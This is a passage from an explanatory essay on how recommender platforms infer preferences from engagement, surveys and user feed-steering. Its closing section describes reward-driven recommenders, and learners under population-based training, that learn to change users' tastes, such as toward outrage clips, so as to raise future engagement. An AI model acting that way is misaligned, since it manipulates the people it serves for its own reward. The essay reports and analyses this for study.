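There is still little evidence from outside this experiment. UNSW's *how do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes research on "resistors", who dislike a platform but join when the disadvantages of staying away become too great. It cites a survey in which students wanted $59 to leave TikTok on their own and would pay $28 for everyone to leave. These figures appear to come from an earlier draft of the paper on this experiment, so they aren't a replication. Some parents do seem to want a way to opt out together. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues describes Wait Until 8th,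 an American pledge not to give children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, which takes effect only once ten families in the same school year have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined.

The brief also points out that lack of self-control and fear of missing out can reinforce each other. If one student stays on Instagram longer than she meant to, her friends would miss more by leaving. The 31 per cent estimate does not include this effect.

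### Volunteers and short breaks

Very few of the people invited to these studies take part. Advertisements for the 2020 time-limit experiment reached about 3.3 million people, of whom 26,000 clicked. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited to the election study completed it. Researchers can adjust for age or education, but not for whatever makes someone willing to leave Instagram for $25 a week. The 2018 experiment excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to stay off Facebook, and these were the people who valued it most. The time-limit advertisements at least didn't mention phone use, so they shouldn't have attracted people who were already trying to cut down.

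The time-limit experiment is also six years old and did not include TikTok. Short videos have since spread to most large platforms, and nobody has repeated the calculation for them.

A few weeks may be too short to show what leaving is like. The first month could be unusually pleasant because it is new, or unusually hard because the habit is still strong. Friends may text someone who is off Facebook for a month but forget to invite them to events after a year.

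### The person who breaks the limit

The 31 per cent estimate counts any use beyond what a person chose in advance as a mistake. But people who set limits don't know what will happen that day. Someone might decide on Sunday to allow herself twenty minutes of Instagram the next day, and on Monday her sister posts the first photographs of a new baby. If she extends the limit, she has not obviously lost self-control.

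Participants in the time-limit experiment often changed their minds. Keeping to their limits would have cut their phone use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, but use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people gave themselves more time. If the limits they set reflect what they really wanted, there was more overuse than the experiment removed, but if the extensions do, there may have been hardly any.

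People's willingness to pay for the limits is some evidence in the planner's favour. After three weeks with the limits, when they knew how annoying it was to be locked out, 58 per cent would still give up money to keep them. But before the experiment, only 5 per cent used any app to restrict their phone use. The rest may not have known about such apps or may have found them too easy to override, but some probably didn't mind the time they spent.

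A short wait could help show which extensions people really want. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied what happened when a limit ran out. Some participants could extend it immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it. If urges fade within a couple of minutes, most people acting only on an urge will give up, while the woman with the new niece will wait. The researchers are now analysing these results with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

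## Using survey answers to correct engagement data

Experiments with time limits and payments show what people want from an app as a whole, but a ranking model needs an estimate for each viewer and each video. A platform can't ask everyone about everything they watch, but it can ask a few people about a few videos, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use everyone else's behaviour to estimate what they would have said. Engineers can then use the survey answers to weight each behaviour instead of guessing. For example, if 60 per cent of the people who finish a video say it was worth their time, and 85 per cent of those who save it do, a save should count for more than a finish.

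*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already surveyed users about individual items. Survey answers are sparse, but a platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users often produces most of the engagement.

### Value as a hidden variable

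In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) applied a similar idea to the notifications Twitter sends to recommend tweets, using a button instead of a survey. They treated value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and other behaviour are imperfect indicators of V. They aimed to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that a user values a tweet given what they did with it.

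To connect V to the data, the researchers had to assume what one signal, called an anchor, meant. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a tweet they value. They also assumed that users value half of all recommended tweets.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Users click on 22.5 per cent of recommended tweets and like 4.5 per cent. Among tweets they mark "See less often", they click on 15 per cent and like 1 per cent. Since users value none of the marked tweets, take 15 and 1 per cent as the rates for every tweet they don't value. For the overall rates to come out right, they must then click on 30 per cent of the tweets they do value and like 8 per cent. It follows that

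P(V = 1 | click) = 0.5 × 0.30 / 0.225 = 0.67

P(V = 1 | like) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.045 = 0.89

One click raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.67, and one like raises it to 0.89.

This version assumes that clicking has no effect on whether someone presses the button. But people often click on a tweet to see what it is before deciding they want fewer like it. If users had clicked on 50 per cent of the tweets they marked, the same arithmetic would give a click rate of minus 5 per cent for the tweets they value. The researchers got negative probabilities for almost every behaviour when they assumed that behaviours were connected only through value.

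Their full model therefore allows clicking to affect the chance of pressing the button. It needs another source for the click rate on tweets that users don't value, and uses notifications that Twitter had sent at random. The researchers assumed that users valued none of these, and half of the ones an algorithm had chosen. The method also requires three things of the anchor:

1. Whatever else a user has done, the chance that they press the button depends on whether they value the tweet.
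2. No other behaviour depends on the press, which is reasonable if it is usually the last thing a user does.
3. A press is equally strong evidence whatever the user did before it.

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table gives the estimated probability of value after some of the behaviours, with and without the link from opening a tweet to pressing the button.

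| Behaviour | Without the link | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Stay more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The model can also learn how the meaning of one signal depends on another, which a simple weighted sum can't. Spending many minutes in the app was strong evidence of value when the user had opened the app from the notification on their phone's home screen (0.906). It was much weaker evidence when they were already in the app (0.641), since the notification probably wasn't the reason they stayed.

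The figures depend on the assumptions, though. If the algorithm had learned to choose notifications that attract clicks, people would click on them more often for reasons unrelated to value, and the model would count the difference as value. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn about this. The assumption that users value half of all tweets also affects the scale, so 0.652 doesn't mean that users valued 65 per cent of the tweets they clicked on.

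The high figure for replies is suspicious because people on X often reply to posts that clash with their values. Someone who enjoys criticizing a senator may never press "See less often", leaving the model with no data to indicate that the reply was angry. The researchers suggested comparing their estimates with survey answers but did not do so. Because V is either 0 or 1, a figure of 0.932 measures confidence rather than strength of preference, as does the count of repeat viewings in the television recommender.

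### Satisfaction surveys at YouTube

In a 2021 post on recommendations, YouTube said it had trained a model "to predict potential survey responses for everyone", and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on how YouTube uses such predictions in its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues also report that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale. This may be why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive options in between. Such a scale can separate videos people loved from ones they merely didn't mind, which matters for measuring strength of preference.

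YouTube continued to use watch time as a measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 system that nominated candidate videos for YouTube's ranking model, which the company judged by how long users spent watching. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, also deployed on YouTube, that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a list of videos meant to maximise long-term user satisfaction. Goodrow's statement in court in 2026 that YouTube isn't designed to maximise time fits this stated aim. To check his statement, an outsider would need to know how much weight YouTube gives to predicted survey answers relative to predicted watch time.

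Engineers also use "satisfaction" for targets that don't use survey answers. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) defines it as a weighted sum of play time, likes, shares and other behaviour, with weights based on how each relates to later time in the app. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, scores a search as unsatisfying if the user rewords the query, and otherwise bases the score on whether they come back.

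### Asking people whether they would return

Meta's *Retentive Relevance* is the most detailed published account of a survey used in ranking. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped.

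The researchers then tried to predict who would watch videos the next day. A model using a month of each user's behaviour was right 78 per cent of the time, and adding the one survey answer raised this to 83 per cent. Answers about whether the video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

This is impressive, but it may not show that the question is a better measure of value. The question asks people whether they will return, so we would expect it to predict returning better than a question about something else. A viewer who can't stop watching boat accidents could truthfully answer "very likely" even if they don't value the videos. Someone who has fixed a dripping tap could not truthfully give that answer, even if a video helped them fix it.

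To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict them for people who had not been surveyed. A video moves up the ranking if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and down if it is below 0.38. Predictions in between have no effect. The researchers set the lower threshold so that about 60 per cent of the predictions below it would be right.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4 per cent and presses of "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. The gain in sessions is tiny, but the rate of likes also rose slightly, so the company got these results without giving up engagement. The preprint, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), presented the measure as a way to capture longer-term intentions, but the published version cautions that the results don't establish longer-run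 effects on what users get out of the platform.

### Clicks that turn into disappointment

People also click on things, give them a chance and regret it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, call the initial uncertainty "hesitation" and carrying on after losing interest "tolerance". Their two surveys, run through a Chinese website for software developers, received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. In the first, 94 per cent said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated, or that they had wasted their time, after looking at something for a while and finding it uninteresting. And 88 per cent agreed that skimming a video, and so watching much less of it than usual, suggests a lack of real interest.

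The researchers turned this last answer into a rule for a Chinese video service. If someone clicked on a video but watched a smaller share of it than they usually do, the system treated the click as either a rejection or weak interest instead of a full success. The researchers tested each version on two separate groups of 80,000 users for a week.

| How the system treated a short view | Change in next-day return | Change in time spent |
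|---|---|---|
| Rejection, first group | +0.67 per cent | −1.18 per cent |
| Rejection, second group | +0.36 per cent | −1.28 per cent |
| Weak interest, first group | +0.15 per cent | +0.03 per cent |
| Weak interest, second group | +0.58 per cent | −1.77 per cent |

More people came back the next day in all four groups, while time spent fell in three of them. A platform that judged the change only by time spent would have rejected it. The daily results ranged from a fall of 1.82 per cent to a rise of 2.70 per cent, so the 0.67 figure is a rough estimate. The agreement between the four groups is more convincing than the result from any one group.

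In this system, survey answers helped to choose the rule, but the ranking uses only behaviour. The rule also favours short videos, like any measure based on the share of a video watched, so twelve minutes of the Roman concrete lecture would probably count as a disappointment. And since the threshold is each person's average, some videos will always count as disappointments, even for someone who enjoys everything.

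### One guess about one film

Instead of predicting someone's answer, a platform can ask them. MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a University of Minnesota laboratory, did this on its home page between March 2023 and May 2024. It asked members to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, analysed 551 of these guesses, from 277 members who rated the film at least a day later.

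The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the recommenders the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. A model that combined every machine prediction with facts about the film and the member explained 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the guess alone explained 47 per cent. Adding the guess to that model cut its squared error by 26 per cent. A member's earlier guesses about other films were no substitute, so people seem to know something about a particular film that their history doesn't show, such as that the trailer didn't interest them.

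Members might have remembered their guess and repeated it when they rated the film. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members said they had not seen but had in fact rated at least a month before. The guesses couldn't have influenced these old ratings, yet still had a correlation of 0.67 with them. But the trained recommenders did at least as well on these films, which were older and had far more ratings.

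Members' own guesses also have a smaller advantage over the trained recommenders at putting films in order, the task that matters most in ranking. When a member later gave two films different ratings, the member's guesses had ordered them correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the recommenders. The comparison covers only 77 members, so the difference could be chance. Asking people therefore seems most useful for predicting how much someone will like a film, and less clearly useful for choosing between two films for the same person.

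The study compares guesses with predictions based on ratings, not on clicks or watch time, so it doesn't show how well predictions based on engagement would have done. It does show that getting answers can take many requests. MovieLens showed the question three million times, and members ignored it 98.8 per cent of the time. People also have some idea of what a film will be like from its title and reputation, but they may have no idea what the next 15-second clip will be like.

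### Ranking by the values people choose

A platform could instead ask people once what they want more of, and apply the answer to every post. The feeds in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* work this way. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, and each value has a weight between −1 and 1 for each user. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3.

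In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one ranked according to a value they held strongly and the other ranked by X, and were asked which contained more of that value. They were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They always recognised feeds ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight of each value themselves, and found feeds that combined several values harder to recognise.

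In 188 of these feeds, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, which means that, ignoring ties, two posts came in the same order in both rankings about 53 per cent of the time. The main test was only whether people could recognise a feed, which they can easily do even if they would soon find it dull. X had already selected all the posts, so the experiments could only rearrange them.

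### What the answers can't correct

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 per cent of viewers are satisfied with a video, and 2 per cent of satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1 per cent of dissatisfied viewers do. Then 75 per cent of the answers will be positive. Bakhshi and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely answer, based on age, region and how much they use the platform. This weighting can't correct for dissatisfied people answering less often than satisfied people of the same age and region who use the platform as much. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender whose researchers are considering rewarding readers for completing a short weekly survey, which might get more readers to answer.

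The great majority of users are never surveyed, so the platform predicts their answers, usually mainly from clicks, watch time and other engagement. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's real answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the video with the higher prediction would get the better answer in about 56 per cent of pairs. Such predictions can still be useful over billions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one video.

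*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) asked viewers whether they were satisfied with a video and took the strong correlation between their answers and their behaviour as a sign that the question was valid. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to their survey had little to do with any single kind of engagement, which they saw as a sign that the question added something new. Both interpretations are reasonable, but either result limits how well a survey can correct engagement data. If answers closely follow behaviour, there is little for the survey to correct, and if they don't, behaviour is a poor basis for predicting the answers of people who were not asked.

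Information about the content helps to some extent. If people who watch boat compilations at midnight often say they weren't worth it, a model can learn to recommend fewer of them at that hour. But it would do so equally for the two viewers with identical logs, even though one of them loved the videos, because other people's answers can only correct the estimate of how much viewers value a minute of watching on average.

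### Coming back as a measure of value

Many platforms prefer to check their rankings against retention, which is whether people keep coming back. Retention has some advantages over watch time, because people have to choose to open an app but can keep watching by doing nothing. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, by Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues at Pinterest, treats return visits to saved content as a key indicator. A return to saved content is probably better evidence of preference than a return to the app, because the person has chosen the same thing twice.

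Retention is still behaviour, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. The students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok were regular users, so a retention measure would have counted them as a success. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues list non-behavioural feedback and optimising for long-term outcomes as open problems. Using retention makes some progress on long-term outcomes but doesn't provide any non-behavioural feedback.

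Ranking by engagement does well on retention. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that retention also falls substantially in such tests, and stays lower for months or years. So engagement must be at least partly related to what brings people back.

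More engagement now doesn't always mean more later, though. Facebook removed some of its penalties on low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

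### The cost to the platform

According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. Tests that short would probably have favoured removing Facebook's penalties and keeping YouTube's trashy videos, and both decisions would eventually have reduced activity. Some of the apparent loss of activity from using other signals therefore comes from measuring too soon.

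Some of it may be real. In the tests of tolerance, three of the four groups spent between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent less time on the service. If advertising revenue follows time, the company would lose more than 1 per cent of that revenue to get about half a per cent more people returning the next day. That could be worthwhile if the extra people stay for years, but a seven-day test can't show whether they do.

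The benefits to users are also harder to measure than the lost time on the platform. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. This was one of its largest changes, yet the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5 per cent. Smaller changes rarely have a detectable effect on satisfaction with a platform, even in very large samples. A manager deciding whether to launch one may therefore know precisely how many minutes would be lost without having a comparable measure of the benefit to users.

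## Users who change their behaviour to steer the feed

A platform that infers preferences from clicks and time spent assumes that people would behave the same way if nobody were recording them. This is the fifth premise of the argument from time spent, and many users know enough about recommender systems to violate it. They swipe past a video they would enjoy because they don't want ten more like it, or give a thumbs-up to a song they dislike because they want others in its genre.

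### Two people who leave after three seconds

We can treat steering the feed as a game between a user and a recommender system. The system moves first by fixing a rule that turns behaviour into recommendations. The user, who has some idea of the rule, then decides how to respond to each item.

Suppose anyone who watches a cake-decorating video for at least ten seconds gets 8 cake videos among their next 20, and anyone who leaves sooner gets 2. Ben finds the video dull and leaves after three seconds. Asha would enjoy the whole video, which is worth 3 to her. In the next batch, the first two cake videos would also be worth 3 each to her, but any more would be worth nothing. Videos on other subjects would be worth 2 each.

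| What Asha does | Value now | Value of the next 20 videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Leaves after three seconds | 0 | 42 | 42 |

Asha therefore leaves after three seconds, and her log entry is identical to Ben's. She would have watched to the end if the app had no memory, even though her tastes would be the same.

The damage to the data depends on how many people do this. Suppose 60 of every 100 viewers are bored by the video and 40 like it. If nobody steers, every three-second visit comes from a bored viewer. If half of those who like it leave early to protect their feeds, a quarter of the short visits come from people who liked the video. The system still makes a good decision about Asha, who wants two cake videos, and is wrong only about the one she left.

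### How steering can help a platform and mislead it

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses a repeated version of this game. In its main example, a platform assumes that every user likes horror films, comedies or both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user likes 8 in 10 horror films and 2 in 10 comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classifies her as liking both genres and shows her equal amounts of each, so she likes 5 in 10 of its recommendations. If she ignores the comedies she likes, it shows her almost nothing but horror, so she likes about 8 in 10 and the platform also gets more clicks.

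But the platform's records show that she never clicks on comedies, which is true only while it keeps its current algorithm. If it considers demoting gory films, it will use those records to predict her response. Cen and colleagues prove that the platform may then expect fewer clicks from a change that would bring more, because users would start clicking on things they used to avoid. Adding more types of user to the platform's model can also reduce clicks, because a new type may leave a user with no way to steer the feed.

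*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models the period when a service is still collecting data on a user's tastes. Users may then exaggerate how their tastes differ from other people's. For example, a jazz fan might skip pop songs that she also likes.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online, of whom 657 remained after exclusions. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player picked songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences between the groups should come from what the researchers had told each group.

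The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they randomly divided participants into three groups. They told one group nothing about how the system learned, another that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the third that it would give more weight to the time spent on each song.

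People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that time mattered. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups. Cen and colleagues had expected people who knew that time mattered to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would widen the spread of times without changing the average. The spread widened, but not significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

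Expecting recommendations had a clearer effect on time. People who expected them spent about a fifth less time on each song, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and rated 3.6 more songs. They seem to have hurried to give the system more to learn from. A platform that treats listening time as interest would have concluded that they liked the music less, although both groups heard random selections from the same songs.

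Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who had heard about listening time used fewer likes, although their instructions never mentioned likes. This reply isn't very strong, because someone who hears that the researchers care about time may conclude that they don't care about likes. The effect of expecting recommendations is more convincing, since each person saw only one description of the study and it didn't reveal which actions counted. But people who expect recommendations may just take more care. If steering were the whole explanation, they should also have responded more strongly to information about how the system learned, and they did not.

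In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described steering the services they normally use, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because the question included examples of steering and the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions whose results often differed. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another leaves a playlist running for a day or two to change the recommendations, so the service must log many hours of music that nobody hears.

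### How common steering is

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of how well AI models can imitate particular individuals, found similar numbers in a later survey of 591 people. Among them, 53 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Netflix users said they rate content to see more or less like it. Rating buttons exist for that purpose, so this hardly distorts the data. But 51 per cent of TikTok users and 31 per cent of Netflix users also said that they scroll faster past things they don't want to see in future, or change how they interact with other content.

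*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues that strategic behaviour by users is probably limited, partly because they rarely think through how the whole system will respond. That is surely true of most people most of the time, but users don't need to think it through to swipe a little sooner. The surveys can't show how much strategic behaviour matters, because someone who steers the feed once a month and someone who steers it every evening can both answer yes.

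Some people steer other people's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. On TikTok, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors. The researchers simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, where people list the books they read. When fans of popular books added niche titles to their shelves, a recommender trained on the data made much better suggestions to readers with niche tastes and lost very little accuracy overall. The campaign worked because the fans' shelves no longer matched their own tastes.

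Field evidence also shows that a recommender can learn from behaviour prompted by something other than taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed their feeds, and the effects on engagement outlasted the campaign. These users were not trying to steer their feeds, and some may have discovered real interests, but the system had no obvious way to distinguish a new interest from a response to the campaign.

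### Telling TikTok to stop

Steering is worth the trouble only if the system responds. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured TikTok's response with automated accounts on simulated phones. They needed accounts with identical histories to compare different behaviour fairly, so they recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it went through its feed, then sent matching data from new accounts. TikTok treated the new accounts as if they had watched the same videos. In a check, four of these clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than fresh accounts did.

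The audit had three phases of 200 videos each:

1. An account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. Clones of this account signalled that they had lost interest. Some skipped every video, while others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not Interested".
3. Half of the clones carried on as before. The other half went back to watching the topic without objecting.

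The researchers ran this sequence five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, 44.5 per cent of the feed was on topic in the cooking and betting runs, and 38 per cent in the fitness runs. Accounts that skipped everything got feeds with 8.5 per cent cooking, 1.5 per cent fitness and 1.5 per cent sports betting.

A separate test with cooking accounts gives the clearest effect sizes for the second phase.

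| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5 per cent |
| Skipped them | 16 per cent |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75 per cent |

Skipping videos on the topic made it appear about half as often, and pressing the button reduced it by 84 per cent, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no history. The accounts that pressed the button had also watched the videos, so their watch time alone suggested a strong interest in cooking. TikTok evidently gives the button enough weight to override watch time.

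The 15 full runs gave less consistent results. The table shows the number of runs in which each difference was statistically significant. A topic counts as having returned if accounts that went back to watching it got significantly more of it than accounts that kept objecting.

| Result | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
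| The topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The topic returned after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Overall, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". Five runs per topic are too few to judge with much confidence whether betting really returns less often than cooking.

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes once users stop pressing the "Not Interested" button. But the accounts in the audit were still watching every video on the topic. Most people who dislike a topic would presumably swipe past it, and the researchers didn't test what happens when users stop pressing the button but swipe past the videos. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the outlet that a button that doesn't work as promised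 would violate the European Union's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded when the article appeared.

The audit used automated accounts, which have no wishes, so it can't show whether TikTok was wrong to bring a topic back. Suppose one person gives up gambling and clears betting tips from his feed, but starts watching them again on a bad night. Another clears out cooking videos because he is tired of them, then takes up baking and watches them again. TikTok receives the same signals from both, since each stops objecting and starts watching, even though the returning topic harms the first person and pleases the second. Kaplan and colleagues call the return a "relapse", but the word fits only the first case.

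They also caution that their accounts never replaced the old interest with a new one, whereas real people often do. A statistically significant drop can still leave someone with far more of a topic than they want, so the results don't contradict users who say the button didn't work for them.

### Contaminated data or a request

Steering makes engagement data a less accurate measure of how much people enjoy each video. It also distorts comparisons between algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes because users, who prefer the old recommendations, are pressing "like" more often to correct the new ones. The platform would launch the worse algorithm. Switching to a signal that people don't think about may help only for a while. If Facebook measured scrolling speed instead of likes, users could learn to control their scrolling too.

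The same behaviour can be better evidence of what to show next than a click made without thinking about the feed. Asha gave up a video worth 3 to her to improve the next twenty, so she must have expected the improvement to be worth at least 3. She was also thinking about her feed as a whole, which is closer to reflective value than to impulse. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research in which TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared so that their feeds would fit their identities. A system that ignored these choices as noise would discard some of the most deliberate feedback it gets.

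Not all steering is this considered. In the survey of TikTok and Netflix users, 11 per cent of TikTok users said they watch or like things they don't particularly enjoy, to be polite or to support the creator. Some of the music listeners wanted to be unpredictable or to hide an embarrassing search. Steering also requires people to be alert and to have roughly the right idea of how the system works. A viewer who is half asleep isn't trying to shape future recommendations, so steering is probably rarest when what people watch on impulse differs most from what they would choose on reflection. Researchers don't yet know whether people who steer end up with feeds they like better.

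A platform could reduce the need for steering by letting people choose between algorithms or say directly what they want, as Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend. TikTok hides "Not Interested" in the Share menu or behind a long press, which gives people a reason to rely on swiping. But a more visible button would not distinguish Ben from Asha, because Ben could press it out of boredom and Asha could press it to avoid a feed full of cakes. The model that estimated the value of Twitter's notifications relied on the assumption that users never press "See less often" on a tweet they value, but Asha might well do so. To tell the two apart, a platform would need one button for "I didn't enjoy this" and another for "I enjoyed this, but don't show me more".

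## Systems that change the preferences they measure

Asha's tastes stay the same while she tries to shape her feed. But a feed might also change its users' tastes, and the platform's later measurements would then partly reflect the feed's influence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system rewarded for keeping people engaged over a long period can increase its reward either by learning what they like or by getting them to like whatever keeps them engaged longest.

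### Three reasons why a log changes

Suppose a viewer watched mostly documentaries in March and mostly angry political clips in April. The recommender may have stopped offering documentaries, so the viewer chose from what was left. Or each clip may have made the viewer angry enough to watch another, but only until the anger faded overnight. Or a month of clips may have changed the viewer's preferences, so that they still choose the clips in May when both are offered again.

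The viewer's preference has changed only in the last case. To detect such a change, researchers would need to give people different feeds, wait until the feeds were the same again, and then offer everyone the same choice. The April log can't show it because the recommender was still choosing the options.

### Documentaries and outrage

Suppose a recommender shows a viewer either documentaries or outrage clips each day. The viewer watches documentaries for 10 minutes a day, regardless of how many they have already seen. They watch outrage clips for 8 minutes on the first day, and each day of clips adds a minute to the time they will spend on clips the next time, up to 20 minutes.

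| Days | Total minutes from documentaries | Total minutes from outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 125 |
| 30 | 300 | 522 |

A system that maximises each day's viewing time always picks documentaries, while one that maximises total viewing time over more than five days picks the outrage clips. By day 30 under the second system, the viewer watches the clips for 20 minutes and would still watch a documentary for 10. The viewer slightly preferred documentaries on day 1, and the system produced the change. An analyst could still report the day 30 figures as a two-to-one preference for outrage, and would correctly predict day 31.

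The system can do this without any concept of persuasion. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and comes to favour those that lead to more total reward, which here is minutes watched. If recommending outrage clips gives viewers a taste for them and so increases later viewing, the software can learn to recommend more of them. Moreish content keeps people watching even when, on reflection, they are no longer interested, but viewers whose tastes have changed may feel no such conflict because they may want the clips on reflection too.

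A system that looks only one day ahead can still change a viewer's taste. If it showed clips on three days as an experiment, and the viewer's new taste lasted, the viewer would watch for 11 minutes on the next day of clips. The system would then switch to clips permanently.

### When a short-sighted learner influences the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether systems built to ignore the future can still learn to influence it. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point on the next turn. A learner trained only on its current points should never cooperate, and with a standard training method it almost never did.

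The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Their training still didn't count future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so they were replaced less often. Another common training method led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs even without this selection.

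Companies do something similar when they train several models on immediate clicks, run them for weeks, and keep the one with the best results. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, but the same logic seems to apply. Choosing between models can reward long-run influence even if each model's training does not.

They also simulated a news site with different types of readers. Showing one type an article at the top of the page always increased that type's interest in the topic, and readers who cared little for the top article used the site less. The researchers scored the recommender on how well it predicted clicks. With population-based training, its predictions improved faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. A single type of reader typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. A log can therefore also change because less predictable readers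 leave, which makes the site more predictable even if nobody's tastes have changed.

The extra influence appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than about 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site. The researchers had programmed the simulation so that articles changed readers' interests, so the results show that a learning method can exploit such an effect if it exists, but not that real readers respond this way.

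### Forecasting the change before launch

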